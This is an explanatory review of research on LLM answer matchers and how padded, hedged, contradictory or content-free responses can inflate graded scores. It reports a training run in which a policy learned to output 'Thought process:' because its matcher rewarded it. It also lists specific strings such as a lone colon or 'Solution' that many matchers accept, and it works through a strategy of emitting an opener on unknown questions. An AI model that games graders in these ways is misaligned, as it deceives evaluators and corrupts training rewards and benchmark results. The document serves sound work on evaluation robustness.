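# Gaming automated answer matchers: can rewritten or padded responses fool language models that grade against a reference answer?

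## What answer matching is and how a score can be inflated

Answer matching is a way of grading free-text responses by machine. A language model, the matcher, receives a question, its reference answer, and the response of an examinee (usually another language model), and outputs a verdict on whether the response agrees with the reference. Developers use the method to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing them, and to supply the reward when they train a model by reinforcement learning. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argued that the method should replace multiple choice, since recent matchers agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The paper did not study gaming, but it raised the concern that an examinee might try to get credit by writing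 something vague or listing several answers.

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had examinees pad their answers, hedge and contradict themselves, and their scores mostly fell. But in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some matchers give credit to a response consisting of a single colon.

### The procedure

Take the question "What is the capital of Spain?", with "Madrid" as the reference answer.

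1. The examinee receives the question alone, without options, and answers in its own words: "Spain's capital is Madrid, in the centre of the country."
2. A program may trim the response. For models that reason at length before answering, Chandak and colleagues pass on only the final answer, which the examinee has to put between tags.
3. The program places the question, the reference and the response in a prompt, together with a rule for what counts as a match, and sends it to the matcher.
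4. The matcher outputs a verdict, here a 1 for "match". The program averages the verdicts over all questions, and that average is the examinee's score.

The rule in step 3 largely determines whether a response passes, and it differs from one prompt to the next. Chandak and colleagues require a response to cover everything in the reference, in any wording, and allow it to contain "additional possible correct answers". The official prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, is stricter. As *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reproduces it, the matcher first extracts one final answer from the response, then must answer "no" if it finds any inconsistency or ambiguity. The response "Madrid, or possibly Barcelona" has a fair chance of passing under the first rule but should fail under the second.

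Verdicts also come in several forms. Khatore and colleagues use binary scoring (0 or 1) and continuous scoring, where the matcher may give partial credit in steps of 0.1. The grading prompt for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, has three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Declining to answer is therefore not counted as a wrong answer. The prompt, printed in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), allows differences in form but not in content. For example, when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "sasha and malia obama" passes despite the lower case, but "Malia" alone fails. For numbers, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) adds an allowed range to the reference, which leaves less to the matcher's judgment.

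### Other ways to grade the same answer

A multiple-choice version of the question would list Madrid, Barcelona, Seville and Valencia, and the grader would only check which letter was chosen. This makes grading trivial, but the options give away information about the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, without showing it the questions. It picked the right option 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

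Exact string comparison removes the answer options but has the opposite problem, because it rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) give the example of "2.00" and "2$", which a grader should treat as equal but a string comparison would not. They measured the problem across 36 models and 15 tasks, using patterns to extract each answer and then comparing it under rules somewhat looser than strict equality. They checked the results against the verdicts of a larger language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample. Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking because of formatting. Models that followed the prescribed format closely also lost credit, often because they wrote too many words around the right answer.

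String equality does reject padded, hedged and blank responses. A grader that accepts paraphrases has to tolerate extra and different words, and every manipulation described below exploits that tolerance. Some systems therefore run the two in sequence. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) applies exact match to search questions first, and sends a response to the language model only if it fails that check and contains an extractable answer. This saves money and rescues correct paraphrases, but it does little against persuasively worded wrong answers, which fail the exact match and go on to the language model.

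The remaining alternative is to have a language model judge whether the response is right without seeing a reference answer. For a question like Spain's capital, the missing reference makes no practical difference. For a graduate physics problem, the judge must come close to solving the problem, whereas a matcher only has to recognise that two expressions mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues point out that matching isn't always easier. If the task is to produce a graph containing a cycle, checking for the cycle is easy, but deciding whether the graph has the same structure as the reference graph can be very hard.

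### Four ways to change the text

Gaming, in this context, is a change to the text of a response that raises its score without making the answer more correct. This definition includes stating a correct answer more clearly, which is harmless because the response earns only the credit it deserves. The problem is gaming that earns credit for responses that don't deserve it. Gaming doesn't have to be deliberate, since training can produce it by accident.

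Padding a response with extra sentences might raise its score, because judges without a reference answer tend to prefer the longer of two responses with similar content. To test this, Khatore and colleagues asked for 10 to 15 sentences instead of the three or four their plain prompt asked for.

A multi-answer response offers several candidates or stays vague among them. The example answer that Khatore and colleagues showed their examinees says that the capital of Spain "is said to be Madrid", then adds that people also point to Barcelona. A subtler example comes from a physics question in their set, which asks how the spectrum of doubly ionised lithium compares with that of hydrogen. The plain response says the wavelengths are one-ninth as long, while the manipulated one says they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", which is true but gives no number.

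In the third kind, a correct answer comes first and a contradiction follows. To build these responses, Khatore and colleagues gave the examinee the answer options and told it to present the most correct and most incorrect ones as equals, with the correct one near the beginning and the incorrect one near the end. An examinee that can do this reliably must already have the answer, so it gains little over just giving that answer. The test still shows whether the matcher gives more weight to an early match than to a later conflict.

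Content-free responses contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues used a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon, along with phrases that introduce reasoning but give none, such as "Thought process:" or "Solution" in several languages. They call these "master keys" because the same string can be marked correct on unrelated questions.

### Error rates and the score

A matcher can err in two directions. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it marks correct, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it marks incorrect. Together with the examinee's true accuracy, the two rates fix the score to expect. Correct responses make up a share of the total equal to the true accuracy, and the matcher accepts a fraction 1 − FNR of them. Incorrect responses make up the rest, and it accepts a fraction FPR of those. So

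expected score = (1 − FNR) × true accuracy + FPR × (1 − true accuracy)

and, after collecting terms,

**expected score = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true accuracy.**

This relation is standard for imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the estimator built on it to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, who wanted to estimate how common a condition is from a test that makes mistakes.

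Suppose an examinee has a true accuracy of 0.40, and the matcher has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a false negative rate of 0.05. Out of 100 responses, the matcher accepts 38 of the 40 correct ones and 6 of the 60 incorrect ones, so the score is 0.44. If the examinee rewrites its responses in a way that raises the false positive rate to 0.25 and changes nothing else, the matcher accepts 15 of the 60 incorrect responses and the score rises to 0.53. An honest examinee with a true accuracy of 0.50 would score 0.525 at the original error rates and rank below the manipulated one.

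Weak examinees can gain the most, because the increase in score equals the rise in FPR times the share of incorrect responses. A manipulation that raises the FPR by 15 points adds 13.5 points to the score of an examinee that is right 10% of the time, but only 1.5 points if the examinee is right 90% of the time. An examinee that answers every question with a colon has a true accuracy of zero, so its score equals the matcher's FPR on colons.

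Ordinary matcher error also distorts scores, even when nobody is gaming the matcher. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw score overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and understates it when true accuracy is above. With the rates in the example, this threshold is two-thirds. Solving the formula for true accuracy corrects this distortion, provided the error rates hold for the responses being graded. Gaming changes the rates, so someone who measured them on plain responses and used them to correct the manipulated score of 0.53 would report a true accuracy of 0.51, when it is 0.40.

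The arithmetic also assumes that each response is clearly correct or incorrect, but a response that gives several answers isn't. If "Madrid or Barcelona" counts as correct because it contains the reference answer, a matcher that credits it makes no error. For a question with one answer, it makes more sense to count such a response as incorrect, because somebody who asked for the capital of Spain and got that reply still wouldn't know it. Under this stricter convention, crediting the response is a false positive. An examinee that hedges when it knows the answer also lowers its true accuracy, so hedging can lower its score even with a perfect matcher.

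### Attack success rate and Cohen's d

Studies of gaming need a number for how well a manipulation worked, and Khatore and colleagues report two besides the average score. The attack success rate is the share of questions on which the manipulated response scores higher than the plain one. Under binary scoring that means a move from 0 to 1, and under continuous scoring any rise counts, even from 0.3 to 0.4. Falls are not subtracted. Cohen's d compares the averages instead:

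d = (average score of manipulated responses − average score of plain responses) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures the spread of scores within the two groups, so d gives the change in units of that spread. A negative d means the manipulation lowered scores on average.

The two measures can easily disagree. Here an examinee answers ten questions plainly and then answers the same ten with hedging:

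| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hedged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Hedging gains the point for question 6 but loses the points for questions 3, 4 and 5, so the average drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and d is about −0.40. The attack success rate is still 1 in 10, or 0.10, and reporting it alone would make the tactic look slightly effective.

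Khatore and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GPT-4.1 mini as both examinee and matcher on the quantitative questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. With continuous scoring, about a third of the hedged responses scored higher (attack success rate 0.326), but the average score fell by almost half a standard deviation (d = −0.478). Some of these successes would probably occur without manipulation, since a second plain response to the same question will sometimes score higher than the first by chance.

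The attack success rate is still useful because, under binary scoring, it equals the most an examinee could gain if it knew in advance which questions the manipulation would work on. In the table, hedging on question 6 alone would have raised the score to 0.6. Examinees don't have that knowledge when they take a benchmark, but training can give them something close to it.

### Scoring a benchmark and rewarding a model

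When a matcher is used to score a benchmark, its verdicts are averaged and the examinee normally gets no feedback. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial certification exams, works this way. GPT-5.1 decides whether a short answer is mathematically or legally equivalent to the answer key, and a second grader, Claude Opus 5.5, gave closely matching scores. This agreement is reassuring about ordinary responses, but it would not reveal a trick that both graders accept. Developers still create pressure to fool the matcher by keeping the prompts and models that score well, though this pressure builds slowly.

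In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to each question. The matcher's verdict on each response becomes its reward, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and an update then makes the rewarded responses more likely. In GRPO, a common training method, the update compares each response with the others in its group. If the matcher accepts one content-free response and rejects seven genuine attempts, the policy learns to repeat only the content-free one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of matchers and other automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. An FPR measured before training describes only the responses the policy wrote then, and its responses change during training. Gupta and Joshi therefore suspect that audits on fixed sets of responses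 understate how often a policy will produce false positives it can exploit, though they add that nobody has yet measured this directly during training.

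## The case for trusting answer matchers

Chandak and colleagues base their case on the claim that a matcher usually needs less knowledge than a judge without a reference, because it can compare two answers even when it couldn't solve the problem itself.

For example, one MMLU-Pro question they reprint asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible process at constant temperature. Gemma 3 27B worked through the formula step by step and got 2.89 J/K, which is about right for the gas alone. But the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total is zero. A judge without a reference would have to notice that the derivation leaves out the surroundings, even though its arithmetic is fine. A matcher given the reference "0 J/K" only has to compare 2.89 with 0.

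To test how hard it is to judge answers without a reference, Chandak and colleagues showed Qwen models each answer option separately and asked whether it was correct. A model earned credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. On MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the models scored close to what they did when answering the questions themselves. This suggests that a judge without a reference can reliably grade roughly only the questions it could answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, likewise found that such a judge can agree well with human annotators overall and still struggle on the questions it could not answer. Good references helped more than a stronger model did. Qwen 2.5 7B with high-quality references agreed better with the annotators than GPT-4o with synthetic ones.

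The argument has exceptions, such as questions that ask for a graph with a given property. If many graphs qualify, even a matcher that compared graphs perfectly would reject most correct answers, because the reference is only one of them. Deciding whether two proofs are equivalent can also be very hard. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the task, and that the way to identify it is to measure both on the benchmarks people use.

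### Scott's pi

They compared graders response by response, since two graders can report the same average while disagreeing about which responses are correct. The simplest measure would be the share of responses on which the graders agree, but this flatters bad graders. If an examinee is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth on 70% of responses. Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure, takes this into account:

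π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one grader marks a share p of the responses correct and the other marks a share q, and m is the average of p and q, then P_e = m² + (1 − m)². For the grader that marks everything correct, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so m is 0.85 and P_e is 0.745. Pi is then about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

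Cohen's kappa, the more common alternative, computes chance agreement as pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are each grader's own share of "correct" verdicts. In the example this gives 0.7, so kappa is exactly 0. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because, for the same observed agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' shares move apart. Kappa therefore penalizes a grader that is too lenient overall less than pi does, and that is the kind of error that matters most for gaming.

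For scale, *Judging the Judges* (2024), which they cite to support the measure, reports an average pi of about 0.96 between human graders on a deliberately simple task.

### Results on mathematics problems

The first test ran Qwen2.5-7B on Level 5 of MATH, the hardest level. Most of the answers are numerical or symbolic, so a rule-based program called MATH-Verify can check them, and Chandak and colleagues used its verdicts as the ground truth. They then measured how well other ways of grading the model agreed with those verdicts.

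| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option checked separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, most probable option | 0.07 |

About half of the responses were correct, so chance agreement is near 0.5. A pi of 0.97 therefore means the matcher and the program disagreed on roughly 1.5% of responses, while a pi of 0.72 means they disagreed on about 14%. The two DeepSeek-V3 results are the most informative, because the same model graded the same responses with and without the reference. A model about 400 times smaller, given the reference, also did far better than DeepSeek-V3 did without it.

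Multiple choice did badly mainly because it counted too many wrong answers as correct, and these false positives made up 85% of its errors. When the examinee had to check each option separately, its measured accuracy was about 50%, close to the matcher's 52%, but pi was only 0.43 because credit often went to the wrong questions. The multiple-choice figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, since a matcher grades the same response that MATH-Verify graded, whereas multiple choice requires a new attempt in another format. Even two free-text attempts by the same model would not always agree.

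### Results on questions graded by people

A program can already grade most mathematics answers, so the test on answers in ordinary language mattered more. Chandak and colleagues split 800 MMLU-Pro questions evenly among GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, and had all four models answer all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Two of the authors graded the responses independently, using web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question, which had four responses to grade.

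The annotators also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had a single correct answer. The comparison used only the questions that met both criteria, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did clearly worse, and for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

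"Human-level" agreement here means only that the matcher compares a response with the reference much as a careful person does. The annotators were not experts in every subject, so they too graded by comparing the two texts. If the reference is wrong, both they and the matcher will be wrong. The annotators also followed a rule much like the one in the matcher's prompt: a response that differed from the reference in format or detail had to contain everything in the reference to count as correct. If that rule is too generous to responses with extra answers, comparing the matcher with the annotators would not reveal it.

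### Rankings and cost

The choice of grading method can change how models rank, which is what many readers of a leaderboard care about. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching, and the order changed. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in rank when they had to answer without options, while several proprietary models tuned for chat, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20% across models, and the best model reached 60%, so the benchmark was further from solved than it had looked. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* also suggests that options inflate scores. It compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options, and that making the wrong options harder did not reliably prevent this.

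Changing the matcher made much less difference. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B produced slightly different rankings, but none of the changes was statistically significant. There was also no sign that these matchers favoured responses from their own model family, a known problem with judges that grade without a reference answer.

Evaluating the 17 models by answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost comes from the text the examinee writes, and models write more when they see options. They typically solve the problem first, and if their answer isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one by one.

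### Why the result depends on recent models

Chandak and colleagues consider answer matching trustworthy only since models came close to human agreement. Llama 2 7B Chat, released in July 2023, already agreed with the ground truth about as well as multiple choice did, or better, but they reject the conclusion that benchmarks could have switched then. They argue that older models were bad at matching, while multiple choice at least reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests, even if that is the wrong thing to measure. In the post announcing the paper, *New paper it is time to move on from MCQs for LLM*, they call paraphrase detection "a skill modern language models have aced".

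This makes the evidence specific to the models tested, so someone who uses an older or weaker matcher can't rely on these agreement figures. Relying on recent models also has a practical advantage, because some of the good matchers have open weights. A benchmark can keep using the same one after a company withdraws its commercial models. Running it at temperature zero removes most of the randomness from its output, which makes the scores easier to reproduce.

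### Which questions are suitable

Without their options, many multiple-choice questions make no sense ("Which of the following is correct?"), and others have several good answers. Before the human grading, Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well each MMLU-Pro question could stand alone, which reduced 12,000 questions to 5,500. The annotators then rejected more than a third of the 800 they sampled. If the sample is representative, fewer than a third of the original questions would pass both steps. Law, psychology and history lost the most, so the agreement figures come disproportionately from science and engineering, where answers are more often numbers or fixed terms.

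For new benchmarks, the authors recommend writing questions with a single answer or listing every acceptable one. Making a complete list is hard. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about English and Kiswahili for early reading lessons. Its authors discovered gaps in their answer lists when many models kept giving the same valid synonym. Comparison with a reference can also miss correct answers that are less specific than the reference, or that cover only part of a question that has many answers (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026).

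For some questions, no list of acceptable answers is possible. In *Locomo-Plus*, a test of conversational memory by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), a user mentions early on that they want to avoid distractions before an exam, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. Many replies would be fine as long as they take the exam into account, so the grader checks whether the reply is consistent with the earlier remark instead of matching it to a reference answer.

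### Matchers in the benchmarks of 2026

Answer matching is now routine. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, two of them use GPT-5.6 Luna as the matcher: HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions on factual knowledge. Together they make up 25% of the index. AA-Omniscience's own score also subtracts points for wrong answers, so the matcher has to distinguish wrong answers from partial answers and refusals.

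Some benchmarks check their matcher against human judgments. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks, uses Qwen3-32B as its matcher and compared its verdicts with human labels on 300 responses. The matcher was right on 278 of them (92.67%). All 300 responses came from GPT-5.2, so the check doesn't show whether the matcher is equally accurate on other models' responses. If its error rate varies between models, their ranking can change, whereas a uniform error rate usually leaves the ranking intact.

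Lelièvre and colleagues take the majority verdict of three matchers from different companies and report how often the three agree. For Kiswahili, each pair agreed on at least 97.5% of the short answers, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94. For English, the lowest figures were 92.8% and 0.77. Kappa falls much further than raw agreement, as expected when most answers are correct and chance agreement is high. Agreement among matchers is weaker evidence for trusting them than agreement with people.

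Developers use matchers in training too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained models to forecast news events in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), using Qwen3-4B to decide whether each forecast matched the outcome. They evaluated the trained models with a different matcher, Llama 4 Scout. The two matchers agreed on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found them accurate at least 95% of the time. The task suits matching because the answers are short and mostly names or places. Evaluating with a second matcher is a sensible precaution, since a trick that worked only on Qwen3-4B would not raise the final scores.

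### Ordinary responses and responses written to fool the matcher

All of these figures describe models' ordinary attempts to answer the question. Agreement is averaged over the sample, so it reveals very little about kinds of responses that the sample doesn't contain. If one of the 493 MMLU-Pro responses had been a single colon and the matcher had accepted it, raw agreement would have dropped by only 0.2 percentage points. A matcher that accepted every single-colon response could still reach a pi of 0.98 on ordinary responses.

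Chandak and colleagues did not test gaming, but they expect people to optimise for any grading method in real use, and suggest that stronger matchers may be needed to rule out cheating. They also cite early evidence that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to disregard its rules, become harder to carry out as models improve. That evidence is only indirectly relevant, because a vague or multi-answer response exploits the matcher's judgment about what counts as a match, without asking it to break any rule. Khatore and colleagues later tested such responses directly.

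They also suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside, so that a model which does well only under answer matching raises suspicion. This would catch an examinee that relies on hedging, because hedging doesn't help in choosing a letter. However, chat-tuned models move up in their own rankings under answer matching without any sign of cheating. A gap between the two scores is therefore a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't by itself establish that an examinee has gamed the matcher.

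## The case that answer matchers are easy to fool

Zhao and colleagues argue that a reference answer protects a grader far less than people assume. They found that matchers often accept responses that contain nothing to compare with the reference, so an examinee can earn credit without knowing the subject. They noticed the problem when a model they were training stopped answering questions and wrote little except "Thought process:", which its matcher, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding.

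### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested answer matchers by taking questions from five sets and pairing each one with the same ten content-free responses: a blank, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases.

Three of the question sets are mathematical: 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 5,000 from MATH, and 933 from AIME, a much harder competition. The other two are Multi-subject RLVR, with 6,000 factual and commonsense questions, and a sample of 5,000 open-ended questions from NaturalReasoning. The five sets total 18,252 questions, which yield about 182,500 verdicts per matcher.

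Every prompt included the reference answer. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive under any rule for paraphrases or partial answers. This makes the result easier to interpret than results on hedged responses, where people can reasonably disagree about what deserves credit.

Seven of the twelve matchers are general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The other five are fine-tuned for matching, and Zhao and colleagues trained two of them to resist this kind of response. The general-purpose models all received the same prompt, with instructions to give a one-word verdict, to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to output "NO" if the solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". A content-free response should get a "NO" under either of the last two instructions.

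### The error rates

The table gives the percentage of content-free responses that each matcher accepted. The figure for each question set is an average over the ten responses. The overall average weights the five sets equally, and the last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Matcher | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
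| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
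| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

LLaMA3-70B accepted four out of five responses that had no content, which makes it useless as a matcher if anyone has a reason to submit such responses. The commercial models accepted far fewer on average, but their rates varied a lot between question sets, and the pattern differed between models. Claude 4 accepted almost none on the Multi-subject questions but more than a quarter on AIME, so a test using only general-knowledge questions would have made it look safe. GPT-4o and GPT-o1 had their lowest rates on AIME and their highest on GSM8K, the easiest mathematics set.

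The matchers also differ in which responses they accept. GPT-4o rarely accepted a comma (3.6% at most), but it accepted one of the opening phrases on 53.6% of GSM8K questions. Claude 4's highest acceptance rate was for the blank response on MATH. General-Verifier, which its developers fine-tuned for this job, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME questions and a full stop on none of them. Someone who knew which response to use could therefore fool it far more often than its average rate of 9.7%, so the highest rate is the relevant one for judging that risk.

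Ten strings don't exhaust the possibilities either: automated searches find further responses of this kind, as Gupta and Joshi report in their survey.

### Accuracy on ordinary responses

Poor matching on ordinary responses does not by itself explain the results in this table. Zhao and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer 2,500 of the questions normally, and five of the authors graded 500 of its responses by majority vote, without help from language models. The team then used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each matcher agreed with those grades. They also ran the matchers on VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, two public tests of reference-based grading with human labels.

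| Matcher | Kappa with human graders | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy | Content-free responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.2% | 84.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.3% | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 92.5% | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 67.7% | 50.2% | 9.7% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same scores on kappa and on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted content-free responses more than four times as often. General-Verifier accepted fewer content-free responses than GPT-4o, even though it is by far the worst of the five at ordinary grading.

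Results on harder ordinary tests may give some indication of how a matcher handles content-free responses. GPT-o1, Claude 4, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-70B rank in the same order on VerifyBench-Hard and on content-free responses. But these are only five models, and the matchers fine-tuned for the task do not fit the pattern.

The contrast is even starker in an audit by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which includes the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. On 1,000 ordinary responses, half correct and half incorrect, this matcher reached a balanced accuracy of 0.987. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of incorrect responses rejected, so

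balanced accuracy = 1 − (FPR + FNR) / 2.

Even if every error had been a false positive, the matcher's false positive rate on these responses would have been at most 2.6%. With the same prompt, it accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 86% of 471 mathematics problems. A second matcher in the audit, xVerify-0.5B, is a small model fine-tuned for matching. Its balanced accuracy was nearly the same, 0.985, so the two cannot be told apart by their results on ordinary responses. But xVerify-0.5B accepted each of the 14 strings in the audit on at most 0.4% of the problems.

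### How both results can be true

The false positive rate that a test reports is a weighted average over the kinds of incorrect response in it:

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

Here each w is the share of incorrect responses that belong to one kind, and each FPR on the right is the matcher's rate for that kind. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B accepts 2.6% of ordinary incorrect responses and 86% of openers. If one incorrect response in a thousand is an opener, the overall rate is 2.7%, an increase too small to notice. If an examinee writes only openers, the weights change and the same matcher's overall rate is 86%.

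One plausible explanation for this weakness is that matchers tend to accept a response whenever they find no contradiction with the reference. Such a matcher would grade real attempts well, because an ordinary incorrect response contains something that conflicts with the reference, such as 2.89 where the reference has 0. But it would tend to accept an opener, which contains no answer and so conflicts with nothing. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues tested this explanation. For the largest models, Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution rather than with the response.

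The effect of fine-tuning is also unclear. A matcher trained on the verdicts of an easily fooled model can be much harder to fool than that model. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 ordinary responses that Qwen2.5-72B had graded. It accepted 1.1% of the content-free responses, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, a small matcher became easier to fool after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's judgments. The matcher did improve on responses that a rule-based checker had failed to accept. It accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But the paper also tests 13 kinds of response meant to fool a matcher, and the trained matcher accepted five of the six that the paper presents as representative more often than the original model had. For example, it accepted 35.0% of responses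 that open by claiming to be correct, up from 21.7%. The trained matcher's prompt included the question and the original's did not, so the training may not be the only cause.

### Filters

Benchmark designers can block some of these responses with a simple program that rejects anything without a letter or a digit before it reaches the matcher. This removes the blank response and the punctuation marks but not the opening phrases, which were the larger problem for GPT-4o. Its rate averages 18.0% on the six openers alone, compared with 14.6% on all ten responses.

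For mathematics, the filter can also require a number or an expression, which none of the ten responses contains. No equally simple rule works for questions answered in words, because "Solution" is itself a word. Chandak and colleagues extract the final answer from between tags, which removes an opener outside the tags but not one that the examinee puts inside them.

Anyone who read a sample of the responses would also notice an examinee that wrote "Solution" every time. An examinee that did so only when it had no answer would be harder to spot. Suppose it is right on 90% of GSM8K questions, can identify the ones it can't answer, and responds to those with the opener GPT-4o accepts most often. If the matcher accepts all its correct answers, the examinee scores 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.536, or about 95%. Near the top of a leaderboard, five points can matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues' table shows that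 benchmark scores could be distorted this way, but they met the problem in a training run and didn't show an examinee doing this on a benchmark.

### The prompt

A more serious objection is that each general-purpose model ran with one prompt, so the rates reflect the prompt as well as the model. The prompt's layout may matter, because it puts the response between the question and the reference. An opener such as "Thought process:" therefore leads almost directly into the correct answer, and a matcher might treat the two as a single solution. Zhao and colleagues did not try putting the reference before the response. But the layout can't be the whole explanation, because General-Verifier's own prompt uses that order, and General-Verifier accepted the same opener on 87.0% of AIME questions.

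Huang and colleagues provide a useful check because they tested Qwen2.5-72B at about the same time with a different prompt. They tried their 13 kinds of response on the 471 mathematics problems that Lyu and colleagues later reused. Some have no content, such as lone symbols and gibberish, while others contain claims to be correct or instructions to the matcher. Their prompt for this model leaves out the question, puts the reference first, and includes an instruction to reject nonsense.

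Qwen2.5-72B accepted just 1.2% of these responses on average, compared with between 54.0% and 87.6% on the three mathematics sets in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different strings, so the prompt may not account for the entire gap. But acceptance on mathematics also fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, which suggests that the prompt accounts for much of the gap. The model's 66.8% figure therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other prompts or strings.

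Huang and colleagues write that all the matchers they tested that generate text before the verdict are highly vulnerable, but their result for Qwen2.5-72B doesn't support such a broad claim. The claim holds up better for small models and for those specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted an average of 12.0% of the responses meant to fool it, ten times the rate for the general model of the same size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of responses that included a claim to be correct and an explanation with no substance.

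A prompt that protects one matcher can also fail to protect another. When Lyu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with the same question-free wording, it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. When Zhao and colleagues included the question, the model accepted that string on no more than 24.2% of the problems in any question set.

### Matchers released in 2026

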